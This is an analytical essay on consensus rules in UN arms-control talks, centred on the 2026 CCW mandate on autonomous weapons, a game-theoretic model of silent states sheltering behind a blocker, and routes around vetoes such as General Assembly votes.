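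Moscow did, however, have ample time to consider the word "negotiate". Schialer's draft had been out for four weeks, and he and the president of the conference had begun consulting delegations about it on 28 October. If the Russian delegation still had no authority to accept the word, Moscow had decided not to give it. A chair can also ask a delegation what wording its instructions do allow, but has to ask while officials in its capital are awake, and 2 a.m. in Geneva is 4 a.m. in Moscow.

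### The rounds of 2021 and September 2026

Something similar had happened at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reported that Russia and other opponents first stopped the expert group from submitting a report on its work that year. The conference then had no agreed draft to start from. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch, but settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got ten days of meetings the following year.

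In September 2026 delegations fought over the expert group's final report, the product of three years' work. The chair, In den Bosch, opened the last session by warning that the time available had "effectively run its course", according to a transcript (United Nations, 2026). Two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions late in the week. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments for their support. On the last day the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted the report that night.

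Human Rights Watch (2026) listed deletions from the text, including references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil said all the previous versions had included the language on reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

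But the report also contained a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States said had "long eluded us". The group agreed that control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law.

Human Rights Watch had urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", and warned that anything less would undo years of progress. Days later, after the deletions, it called the adopted text a "sufficient foundation" for negotiations. The later judgement may well be right, but a campaign group with no vote and no government to answer to had lowered its minimum within days, and governments under pressure can do so just as easily.

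The three mandates show how far the majority got in five years.

| | December 2021 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "further consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| Product | "possible measures" | "a set of elements of an instrument" | "an instrument" |
| Legal status | Open, with existing protocols as one example to consider | Open, "without prejudging its nature" | Open until the drafting ends |
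| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Time | 10 days in 2022 | 10 days a year, 2024 to 2026 | Two years, with a report in 2028 |

The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 mandate. The required product has grown in each round, from measures to elements to a whole instrument, but the opponents did not have to concede in any round that it would be legally binding.

### The case for the compromise

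Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", according to JURIST, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The text keeps Russia, the United States and other military powers in the talks for two more years. The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol in 2028, and an "instrument" can become one, as happened with Protocol V.

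In September Singapore had made the usual argument for consensus on autonomous weapons, saying that a treaty without the most capable states would "hardly be considered effective". Two years may also be enough to negotiate a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was directly involved in the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can do it within 15 months.

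However, the compromise postpones the hardest decision to 2028. Any party will be able to block a protocol then, and the mandate gives neither Russia nor the United States a reason to change its position. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The supporters' best hope is probably to get a complete text with real prohibitions drafted. Even if Russia blocked it in 2028, they could take it to another body, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. But the group must draft by consensus, so Russia and the United States can keep prohibitions out of the text from the start.

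### Fixing a minimum and a walk-away point

A negotiator can notice this kind of slide by comparing each new version with the first one instead of the previous one. The comparison fits on one page, with a line each for the task, product, legal status, content, deadline and decision rule. A chair can make the comparison easier for everyone by showing the opening draft beside the current one. At 2 a.m. on the night of 20 November, while delegates were still arguing about a verb, such a page would have shown that the draft no longer specified a legal status.

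The page is of little use unless the supporters have decided beforehand which lines they can trade. Some of the seven sponsors had come close to setting a minimum in public. Brazil said in September that if the expert group continued, it should have "a clear mandate to negotiate an instrument". The 2 a.m. text met that condition, but Brazil allowed the adoption of a text that did not. Panama said it would propose cutting the group's meetings to five days at most if the new mandate merely resembled the old one.

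A minimum holds better when governments write it into their delegations' instructions. Delegates can then truthfully say they have no authority to accept less, which gives them the same advantage Russia claimed. Several states should adopt the same minimum, because refusing a weak text in a consensus forum means blocking it, and a supporter that does so alone will take the blame for the failure.

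A state's minimum is what the text must contain, while its walk-away point is where no decision becomes better than the text on offer, which depends on the state's alternatives. The supporters had at least one alternative inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference convened under Article 8. In September the campaign counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, as Human Rights Watch reported. Such a conference might also have decided by consensus, but it would have begun with a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

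States that think rules without Russia and the United States are worth little were right to accept the 3.30 a.m. text, but those ready to write a treaty without the two countries should have refused it, because the new mandate gives every hesitant government a reason to wait until 2028.

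## Silent states behind a visible blocker: the incentive and how to detect it

Campaigners blamed Russia more than anyone else for the weak mandate of November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, relayed complaints of obstruction "largely by Russia" and added that other leading developers of AI weapons, such as the United States, also want fewer restrictions. In a consensus forum, one objection is enough to stop a decision, so states that agree with Russia have little reason to say so and would mostly take on a share of the blame if they did.

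Treaty supporters therefore could not tell from the last night of the conference how many opponents they had. The number matters because a concession that satisfies Russia is wasted if five other states were relying on Russia to object.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this incentive in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. A group needs one member to do something unpleasant that benefits everyone. For example, when the power fails in a street, one household has to ring the electricity company, and every household would rather a neighbour did it.

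Suppose that n states want a text to fail. Each gains b if it fails, and a state that blocks it loses c in reputation, where c < b. A state that blocks gets b − c for certain. A state that stays silent gets b if at least one other state blocks, and nothing if the text passes because nobody does.

In the symmetric equilibrium, where all n states behave alike, each stays silent with the same probability q. The other n − 1 states all stay silent with probability q^(n−1), so silence is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. States will leave the choice to chance only if silence and blocking are worth the same:

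b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The text passes with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), even though n states wanted it to fail. If a state loses a fifth as much by blocking as it gains when the text fails (c/b = 0.2), this probability is 4% for two such states and rises towards 20% as n grows.

| States that want the text to fail | Probability that each one blocks | Probability that nobody blocks | Average number of blockers |
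|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.6 |

As the number of states opposing a text grows, each one blocks less often, so the average number of blockers stays almost the same. An observer who sees one or two blockers can therefore hardly tell whether two states oppose the text or ten.

The model is crude because diplomats do not decide at random whether to object. They talk to one another beforehand, and they can wait to see whether another state objects, since any state may do so until the chair brings down the gavel. Ten opponents who could see that nobody else was going to object would rarely let a text through by accident, so the 0.17 in the table is probably too high for a real conference.

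### When blocking costs some states less

Blocking harms some states more than others. Suppose that four states oppose a text, and that the harm to each from blocking would be 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 times what it would gain. The natural outcome is that the first state blocks and the others keep quiet. If the first state gives in, the second objects rather than lose. The fourth never objects, because it would rather accept the text than take the blame.

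The model allows other outcomes, including one in which the second state blocks and the first stays silent. In another, the first two states each block at random, the first with probability 0.70 and the second with probability 0.95, even though the first loses less by blocking. In experiments that Diekmann reported in 1993, by contrast, the people who lost least by volunteering did so more often. Diplomats probably behave the same way, since they usually know which delegation cares least about criticism.

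Russia has had little to lose by blocking an arms treaty since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because most of the governments that would criticise it were already imposing sanctions on it. Some governments may even benefit overall from refusing a UN treaty because of what they gain at home. Those governments will object whether or not anyone else does, so they do not face the dilemma.

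If the model is right, other opponents should stay quiet as long as the blocker holds out, and one of them should come forward when it yields. Both predictions can be tested against cases.

### Open and quiet opposition in the CCW

In 2018, states could still reject a treaty on autonomous weapons without much embarrassment. According to campaigners, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law at the expert group's April session. Their August list was Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, recorded that the British government considered existing law sufficient and had rejected a ban.

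Five open objectors are more than the model would normally produce. For five of ten opponents to speak out on average, the loss from doing so would have to be less than 1 per cent of the gain. But rejecting a treaty in a speech is a much smaller step than stopping a meeting, so the table below separates the two.

| Year | Who stopped or shortened the work | Who spoke or voted against binding rules | Who was doubtful but less visible |
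|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Russia, which wanted fewer meeting days | Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the UK and the US, at one session or both | China, which favoured a ban on use but defined the weapons very narrowly |
| 2021 | Russia, with other opponents | India, Russia and the US | The UK, which still considered existing law sufficient |
| 2022 | Russia, over the agenda and meeting days | Russia | The US, the UK and four allies, which proposed non-binding principles |
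| 2024 | Russia, over the rules of procedure | Belarus, North Korea and Russia, in the General Assembly | India, which had voted against in 2023 |
| 2026 | Russia, over the agenda and the word "negotiate" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the US, in the General Assembly's First Committee | India and the UK |

Russia appears in every row of the second column. The United States opposed a treaty in 2018 and 2021 but voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, when Russia voted against them. The model predicts this pattern for a state when another state is more willing to block.

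In 2025, under a new administration, the United States voted against the UN resolution. Russia had not yielded, so the model does not explain the change. The US government most likely no longer saw opposing a UN resolution as a disadvantage.

India's open opposition, by contrast, has declined. It interrupted a campaign group's statement in July 2022 and voted against the resolution in 2023, but did not vote against in 2024 or 2026. Observers disagreed in 2026 about whether to count it as an opponent. After the review conference, Jurist named the United States and Russia as opponents, and The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* added Israel. Two months earlier, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* had quoted Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, which also listed India. India's votes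 are consistent with either a softer view or a recognition that it no longer needed to object.

### Britain, France and Germany in 2026

On 21 November 2026, the Guardian reported that Britain, France and Germany had also quietly resisted being bound. If that is right, three governments that say they want rules let Russia take the blame for the lack of them.

The official record supports the claim well in Britain's case. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states saying that the expert group's draft was ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* noted that France, Germany and 12 other NATO members had joined the statement and that Britain had not, although it repeatedly calls the CCW its preferred forum. Two months later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Foreign Office minister Stephen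 Doughty told Parliament that Britain prefers the CCW because it is inclusive, has expertise and works by consensus, so "its conclusions will have the most meaningful impact".

Britain took the same position at the preparatory meeting of September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus on the expert group's report. China asked in the same session for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. A government that sincerely thinks rules are worthless without Russia and the United States would talk like this, but so would one that is glad Russia will refuse, since a condition that another state is sure to fail commits it to nothing.

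France and Germany had signed much more. Both were among the 44 states whose working paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting repeated the call for negotiations (United Nations, 2025). Germany's incoming coalition had also promised action on autonomous weapons in 2021, according to Amnesty International UK.

But the paper calls only for "an instrument", which need not be binding, and France had wanted only parts of it to be binding. Both governments could support negotiations in good faith and still resist a text that bound them on every point. The Guardian's claim is therefore consistent with their signatures, although it would be unfair to group them with Britain, which did not sign.

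### Pakistan and the fissile material treaty

Since 2010 Pakistan has been the state openly blocking negotiations on a fissile material treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. It objects that a ban on future production alone would freeze its disadvantage against India, which it says has larger stocks. It adds that India can now build up those stocks more easily. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual conditions. India can therefore import fuel for its power reactors and keep its own uranium for weapons.

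Pakistan tells its critics that it is not the only obstacle, and the history partly supports this. The Conference failed to negotiate the treaty for more than a decade before 2010, and Pakistan was not the problem in those years. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on outer space, and in 2004 the United States declared that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively. President Obama reversed that position in 2009, and Pakistan joined the consensus on that year's programme of work before refusing the talks the following January.

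This is the clearest case of the model's second prediction. Pakistan could agree to the treaty in principle while other states blocked it, and had to object openly only after they gave in. Other states may be in the same position now. Israel joined the consensus to open talks in 1998, but the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn later reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had privately told President Clinton that Israel would never sign. India says it supports a treaty, but only one that leaves existing stocks alone.

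The General Assembly's votes do not show conclusively who else objects. In 2012 the Assembly voted 166 to 1, with 21 abstentions, to set up an expert group on the treaty. Pakistan cast the only vote against. Israel, which feared the treaty, abstained, and so did many Arab states, which found it too weak and want it to cover existing stocks as well.

Pakistan has said that the negotiations must cover existing stocks, and in 2015 it submitted a paper to the Conference on what such a treaty could contain. Nobody has tested this condition by accepting it. If the other members did, Pakistan would have to negotiate or find another reason not to, and India and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises would have to say openly that they will not discuss their stocks. Those six states prefer the present situation, in which Pakistan gets the blame. Pakistan is therefore right that it is not the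 only obstacle to a treaty that would cover stocks, but it is the only state that openly refuses to start talks on a treaty that would leave them out.

### Vetoes in the European Union

The European Union offers more cases, because its members still decide by unanimity on foreign policy, sanctions and tax. A member that abstains does not prevent a decision, so silence counts as consent there too. Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, has collected the publicly known vetoes since 2011. Hungary accounts for roughly two in five, far more than any other member, and many countries share the rest.

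His count shows which governments volunteered to object, but not how many agreed with them, because a government that was content with Hungary's veto does not appear in it. Hungary's large share fits the idea that the member with the least reputation to lose does most of the blocking, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Viktor Orbán's government disagreed with the others more often.

Two events from 2025 provide limited evidence. In July, Slovakia was the last EU member holding out against a package of sanctions on Russia, because it wanted guarantees about its gas supply. Hungary shared the worry about gas and could leave most of the blocking to Slovakia. In December, the European Commission wanted to finance a loan to Ukraine from Russian state assets frozen in Belgium, and designed the plan to pass by qualified majority.

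Hungary's veto could not then help other members that disliked the plan. Belgium, which feared that Russia would sue, opposed it openly, and Italy, Bulgaria and Malta joined Belgium in a statement asking for alternatives. The leaders dropped the plan and borrowed the money jointly. Members that had left it to others to object on Ukraine spoke up when no veto protected them. But they were worried about legal and financial risk, which Hungary had never raised on their behalf, so they may not have been hiding behind its veto before.

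Hungary's change of government in 2026 may be a better test. If other members had been relying on Orbán, some of them should object now that he is gone, above all on Ukraine's accession, where each step needs every member's agreement. But Péter Magyar, whose party won the April election, had opposed fast-track membership for Ukraine, so Hungary may still oppose it. An objection from Prague might also be new rather than previously hidden, because the Czech Republic has had a more sceptical government since December 2025. Ovádek's count grows by only a few vetoes a year, so six months without a new one after Orbán's defeat would not prove that he had stood alone.

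### Supporters who count on a veto

A state may also do the opposite and support a text loudly because it is sure another state will block it. Suppose it gains r in reputation from its support, would lose d if the text bound it, and thinks others will block the text with probability p. Supporting the text benefits the state if r is larger than (1 − p)d. If the loss from being bound is ten times the gain in reputation, the state benefits only when it thinks the probability of a block is above 90 per cent.

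The Biological Weapons Convention negotiations came close to this in 2001. States had worked for more than six years on a protocol to verify compliance with the convention when the United States rejected the draft that July. China, Iran and Pakistan had large reservations of their own, but they never had to say whether they would have accepted the draft, and they could join everyone else in blaming Washington.

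In 2026, fewer states supported the more specific proposals on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states voted to ask the CCW for negotiations on "an instrument". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for campaigners, found that 130 states had at some time expressed general support for a binding treaty. Only 76 had said by September that the expert group's text was a good basis for negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW.

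Some of the drop has an innocent explanation. All 193 UN members can vote in New York, while the CCW has 128 parties. A small delegation may also never have got round to commenting on the text. Still, a state that backs the general idea but avoids every specific text deserves a closer look.

A supporter that wants the talks to fail does best by refusing every compromise, so firmness does not prove sincerity. The four sponsors that accepted weaker wording on the last night of the 2026 conference behaved like states that wanted a result.

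### Other reasons for silence

Most silent states are probably not secret opponents who benefit from the obstruction. Automated Decision Research recorded statements by only 49 countries at the expert group's March 2026 session, whether for themselves or for a group, so at least 79 of the 128 parties did not speak on the subject. During that week, 26 countries supported negotiations on the text for the first time, partly through a statement by the African Group. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that the total rose from over 40 to over 70 in five days. Many of those governments had probably been silent because they had few diplomats in Geneva and no pressing interest, and were happy to sign once someone else had done the drafting.

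Silence from active delegations is more informative than silence from inactive ones, because active delegations clearly have the staff to speak. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a binding treaty, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. An observer should start with those five.

Alliances can also keep a state quiet, though this explains less than one might expect. A government that depends on American protection may prefer not to vote or speak against Washington, whatever it thinks of the text. But 17 of NATO's 32 members signed the November 2025 working paper, and another, the Netherlands, had a good reason not to take sides because it was chairing the expert group. Britain was also free to sign as a NATO member, but chose not to.

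### Tests an observer can run

Recorded votes in the General Assembly are the easiest test, since every UN member has to choose and anyone can look up the result. Separate votes on single paragraphs give more detail. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate listed ten paragraphs of the resolution on autonomous weapons that Russia had voted against and said it had abstained on all the others put to a separate vote.

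An Assembly vote does not show how a state would behave if its choice had consequences. Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding, so a state can vote yes without committing itself to anything, as the American votes of 2023 and 2024 suggest. A vote also records only one government's view on one day. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour in 2025, and more voted yes a year later, but neither majority helped the supporters when the CCW had to decide.

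A written proposal is better evidence because a government has to specify the rules it prefers, and usually has to clear them with its defence ministry first. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from Australia, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their title refers to prohibitions "on the basis of" existing humanitarian law. None of these 11 states signed the paper that called for negotiations later that year.

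The European papers show a different pattern. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint proposal on how the expert group might structure its recommendations (United Nations, 2022). All of them except the Netherlands, the future chair, signed the call for negotiations three years later. Co-sponsorship was thus a fairly good guide to which states would support negotiations, and by that measure Britain, which was not a co-sponsor, was closer to the United States than to France.

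The 11 sponsors do not necessarily oppose a treaty. Some may have signed out of loyalty to an ally, and others may have thought that a modest text had the best chance of consensus. The test also misses states that never write anything, which may oppose a treaty or merely lack staff.

In an explanation of position, a delegation states for the record why it voted as it did or what it understands a text to mean. These statements are most useful when they qualify a yes vote. If a state votes for a resolution and then explains that it sees no need for new law, an observer knows not to count it as a supporter of such law. Explanations from open blockers are less useful because their opposition is already known. Explanations are also voluntary, so a silent beneficiary can decline to give one.

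The most revealing test is a conditional offer. A chair or a group of supporters offers the blocker what it says it needs if it lifts its objection. If the blocker accepts and the text goes through, its stated reason was real and no other state was relying on its objection. If it accepts and another state then objects, that state had been silently benefiting from the block. A refusal suggests that the stated reason was a pretext, though the delegation may also lack instructions or doubt that the others will keep their word.

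Such an offer is hard to make, because the concession may itself be bad. No responsible chair could have tested Russia by granting its November 2026 demand for a power to stop observers from speaking. A hidden opponent can also attack the concession instead of the text, which makes its objection look principled. If the Conference on Disarmament had accepted Pakistan's condition on stocks, for example, India could have refused on the ground that the members had always discussed a ban on future production, and nobody could have proved that this was a pretext.

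An easier test is to ask the silent states directly. Supporters could ask Britain to declare that it will accept negotiations on a binding protocol if Russia and the United States do. Britain says it wants a way forward with broad support, and their agreement would provide it, so a refusal would show that Britain has objections of its own. Agreeing would commit Britain to very little while Russia looks immovable, so supporters should ask when Russia seems close to yielding and Britain could be held to its promise.

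## Getting past a blocker without leaving the United Nations

Supporters may learn from a direct question how many states back a blocker, but the objection remains. UN practice gives the chair and the majority several ways to proceed despite it. The mildest is a ruling from the podium, which takes a minute, and the strongest is a vote in the General Assembly, which can produce a treaty. Generally, remedies that give the majority more leave the blocker with less reason to respect the result.

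### A ruling from the chair

A chair's ruling can be enough to protect a speaker, as it was when Russia and India interrupted a campaign group in July 2022.

A bolder chair can also rule that consensus exists while a state is objecting. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia alone opposed the final agreements. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared them adopted. She told Bolivia that consensus did not give one delegation a veto and promised to record its objection. Bolivia protested, but the agreements stood.

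The same move had worse results in Doha two years later. The president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, declared an extension of the Kyoto Protocol adopted while Russia was trying to object. Six months later, in Bonn, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to adopt the agenda of one of the climate treaty's standing bodies unless it included an item on how the parties make decisions, and the body lost its entire two-week session.

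A chair can most safely overrule an objector when the objector is alone and cannot easily retaliate. Chairs in arms control have another reason for caution, because many military powers take part in consensus forums only on the understanding that nobody can outvote them.

### Carrying on informally

A chair who cannot get an agenda adopted can let delegations talk off the record, as Brazil's ambassador did in March 2022. A review conference in November 2026 seems to have run entirely off the record. Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rauf says the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules, which deprived it "of its mandate to review the Convention".

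The parties still agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group. They could do so because parties in a consensus forum can decide anything that nobody opposes, even without an agenda. Working informally therefore overcomes a state's objection to opening a meeting, but not an objection to its result.

The habit also makes obstruction easier. Once delegations expect a meeting to go ahead informally, a state can block the agenda without being blamed for a cancelled conference.

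### Letting the objector step aside

A state that dislikes a text can let it pass and declare that it does not consider itself bound. The chair has to find a formula that both sides can accept, as in the 2023 ammunition talks. A General Assembly working group drafted the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management, a set of voluntary commitments on keeping ammunition safe and out of the wrong hands. Ebo and Prizeman report that Russia and Belarus found the text unbalanced. Russia also objected to references to gender and to treaties that not all states have joined.

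Russia first asked the group to record that no consensus existed. Other delegations resisted strongly, and after long negotiations Russia withdrew the proposal. The procedural report instead recorded that the group had adopted its final report "without a vote". The phrase is accurate whether or not everyone agreed, so each side could interpret it in its own way.

Russia then abstained when the Assembly established the framework. In June 2025 it told the states preparing the framework's first meeting that it had no obligations under the framework and would not submit reports. The framework therefore went ahead without one of the world's largest holders of ammunition.

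Ebo and Prizeman worry that dissociation encourages states to pick the parts of an agreement they like. In July 2023, 11 states including China, Iran and Russia accepted a UN report on information security while reserving the right "to interpret or reject" provisions that conflicted with their national policies. Later negotiators are less likely to reuse wording from which a state has dissociated itself. Ebo and Prizeman suggest separating elements that are fundamental to the subject from peripheral ones. By that test, the United States did little harm to a cybersecurity report in 2025 when it dissociated itself from references to gender and development goals, while Russia's rejection of the entire ammunition framework was much more serious.

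Dissociation fails when the objector wants no one to have the text. Russia could have let the others negotiate in November 2026 and stayed out of the result, but it refused. This suggests that it opposed the norm itself, not just being bound by it.

### A motion to take no action

Under the General Assembly's rules, a delegate can move to adjourn the debate on a proposal. Diplomats call this a no-action motion. Two speakers support the motion, two oppose it, and the Assembly votes immediately. If the motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its content.

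In September 2024, the General Assembly used a no-action motion to get past a late Russian amendment to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. Russia had said it would distance itself from the pact if the others left the amendment out. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and Mexico seconded the motion. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the pact without a vote.

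The motion let states with some sympathy for the amendment reject its timing without rejecting its content. It helped that African states proposed the motion, because Russia likes to present itself as their ally against the West. But the vote did not resolve Russia's complaint that delegations had never had time to negotiate the pact paragraph by paragraph, and Russia distanced itself from the pact, as it had threatened.

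Obstructing states can use the same device. During the 1990s, China repeatedly used no-action motions in the UN Commission on Human Rights to prevent votes on resolutions about its own record. The motion favours the side with more votes, and it is no help in a forum that does not vote, such as the CCW, where a motion to set aside Russia's demands would itself have needed consensus.

### Voting on procedure only

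Ebo and Prizeman's suggestion that states keep consensus for substance and drop it for procedure has precedents. At NPT review conferences, a simple vote can settle a procedural matter at once. The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, adopted a similar rule at their first conference, in Cancún in August 2015. They try for consensus on everything, but if that fails, a simple majority decides procedural matters and a two-thirds majority decides substantive ones.

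Under the Cancún rules, a vote on the first morning could have ended the dispute over observers that opened the November 2026 conference. Russia would almost certainly have lost the vote, but it would still have had its full say on the treaty.

Deciding what counts as procedure is difficult. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot veto procedural decisions, but in 1945, before the Council first met, they declared that they could veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. Diplomats call this the double veto. Conferences can avoid it by letting the president classify each question, subject to appeal to the majority. A negotiating mandate would probably count as substance under any honest classification, so a blocker could still veto it.

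Ebo and Prizeman also propose different decision thresholds for different kinds of substantive outcomes. Outcomes that states must carry out at home would require consensus, while political declarations would need a lower threshold. This would help a majority that wanted only a declaration, but treaty supporters would still need the blocker's agreement.

Above all, a consensus forum can adopt such a rule only by consensus. The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty were able to adopt one because they were writing rules for a new body, in which no state yet had a veto.

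### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

In the General Assembly, a single state can force a vote by objecting but cannot stop a decision. For example, the First Committee adopted a resolution against the illicit trade in small arms without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, but had to vote on it in October 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), 178 states voted for it and only the United States voted against. Important questions, including those of peace and security, need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

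Any UN member can table a draft resolution in the General Assembly, so supporters of a blocked treaty don't need permission from the forum where it was blocked. They can ask the Assembly to adopt a finished text and open it for signature, or to convene a new negotiation. Since 1996, they have taken the first route twice and the second once on major arms treaties.

| | Test-ban treaty | Arms Trade Treaty | Nuclear ban treaty |
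|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters moved | A finished text | A finished text | The mandate to negotiate |
| Adoption | September 1996, in the Assembly | April 2013, in the Assembly | July 2017, in a conference the Assembly convened |
| Vote (for, against, abstaining) | 158, 3, 5 | 154, 3, 23 | 122, 1, 1 |
| Ratifications needed | 44 named states | Any 50 states | Any 50 states |
| In force | No | Since December 2014 | Since January 2021 |

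### The test-ban treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating it in January 1994, and by the summer of 1996 nearly all its members had accepted the text. India did not accept it because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date and objected to the clause on when the treaty would take effect.

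That clause, Article XIV, requires 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it enters into force. They are the states that took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a clause of this kind because they did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. India, which was on the list, complained that the other states were trying to force it into a treaty it had already said it would not sign.

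In August India withheld consensus, so the Conference could neither adopt the text nor send it to the General Assembly. Australia therefore submitted the same text directly to the Assembly and asked it to resume its fiftieth session. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty, with only India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

Australia could not use the move to fix Article XIV, because changing the clause would have reopened the bargain with the nuclear powers, whose acceptance made the treaty worth having. The Assembly bypassed India's veto over the text, but India and 43 other states each kept a veto over the treaty's entry into force. At the end of 2025, the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44. India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed; China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification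 in 2023.

Supporters of a blocked treaty should therefore read its final clauses as carefully as its prohibitions. A clause that names the states whose ratification is needed makes sense if the treaty is worthless without them, as Britain, China and Russia believed. But it also lets any one of those states block the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it, just as a single state can block a text under the consensus rule.

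### The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013

The General Assembly convened the talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, but they still required consensus. In 2009 the United States made consensus a condition of its support, and the Assembly wrote that requirement into the resolution that called the conference. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time on the last day.

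Supporters planned the second conference better. When the Assembly convened it in a December 2012 resolution, it asked the conference's president to report back as soon as possible after the closing date, 28 March 2013, so that the issue would return to a body that could vote.

On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected. Some delegations argued that support from almost everyone else amounted to consensus; Russia and others strongly rejected that reading. The president, the Australian ambassador Peter Woolcott, could have followed Espinosa's example, but he ruled that there was no consensus and that the conference could not adopt the treaty.

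Woolcott's ruling delayed supporters by only five days. They took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later told the secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour, which would make the count 156 to 3 with 22 abstentions. Because Woolcott had respected the consensus rule, opponents could not claim that he had cheated them. A chair can apply that rule strictly when supporters can take the text to a vote in the Assembly.

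The supporters ended up with a weaker text because they had drafted it to satisfy every state in the room and kept its concessions when they took it to New York. For instance, the treaty's export controls apply to ammunition but its record-keeping rules do not, a limit the United States had insisted on. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. China, Russia and India abstained, though China joined in 2020. Since any 50 ratifications were enough, none of those four could prevent the treaty from taking effect.

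### The nuclear ban treaty of 2017

States that wanted to prohibit nuclear weapons had no draft treaty to take to another forum, because the Conference on Disarmament had never started negotiating one. They moved the negotiating mandate out of the Conference and took great care over the rules.

States that wanted a ban on nuclear weapons began with a working group in 2016. The General Assembly told the group's members to "make their best endeavours to reach general agreement" but did not require consensus. On the final day Australia, which opposed a ban, unexpectedly asked for a vote on the group's report. The group adopted the report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, and so sent the Assembly a clear recommendation to open negotiations in 2017.

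In December 2016 the Assembly convened the negotiating conference by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution did not specify how the conference should make decisions, so the Assembly's rules, which allow voting, applied. The conference then adopted its own rules, under which it would do its best to reach consensus and could vote if that failed. By contrast, the resolution on the cyber talks of 2021 to 2025 required the working group to "act on the basis of consensus". Moving a subject to the Assembly does not remove the veto if the sponsors write a consensus requirement into the new mandate.

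No nuclear-armed state took part, and neither did most of their allies. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, cast the single vote against the treaty, which it said conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and undermined the NPT. Singapore abstained.

France told the First Committee that October that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons, and criticised the negotiators for ignoring the security context. Supporters reply that they wanted first to establish that the weapons are unacceptable, and that the nuclear powers had blocked every other route. Both points can be true, because the nuclear-armed states' inability to control the result made the conference possible and was also part of why they stayed away.

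### Why a voting fallback matters when nobody votes

In 1996 and 2013, supporters turned to a vote only after consensus had failed. Delegates negotiate differently when the conference can vote from the start, even if it never holds a vote.

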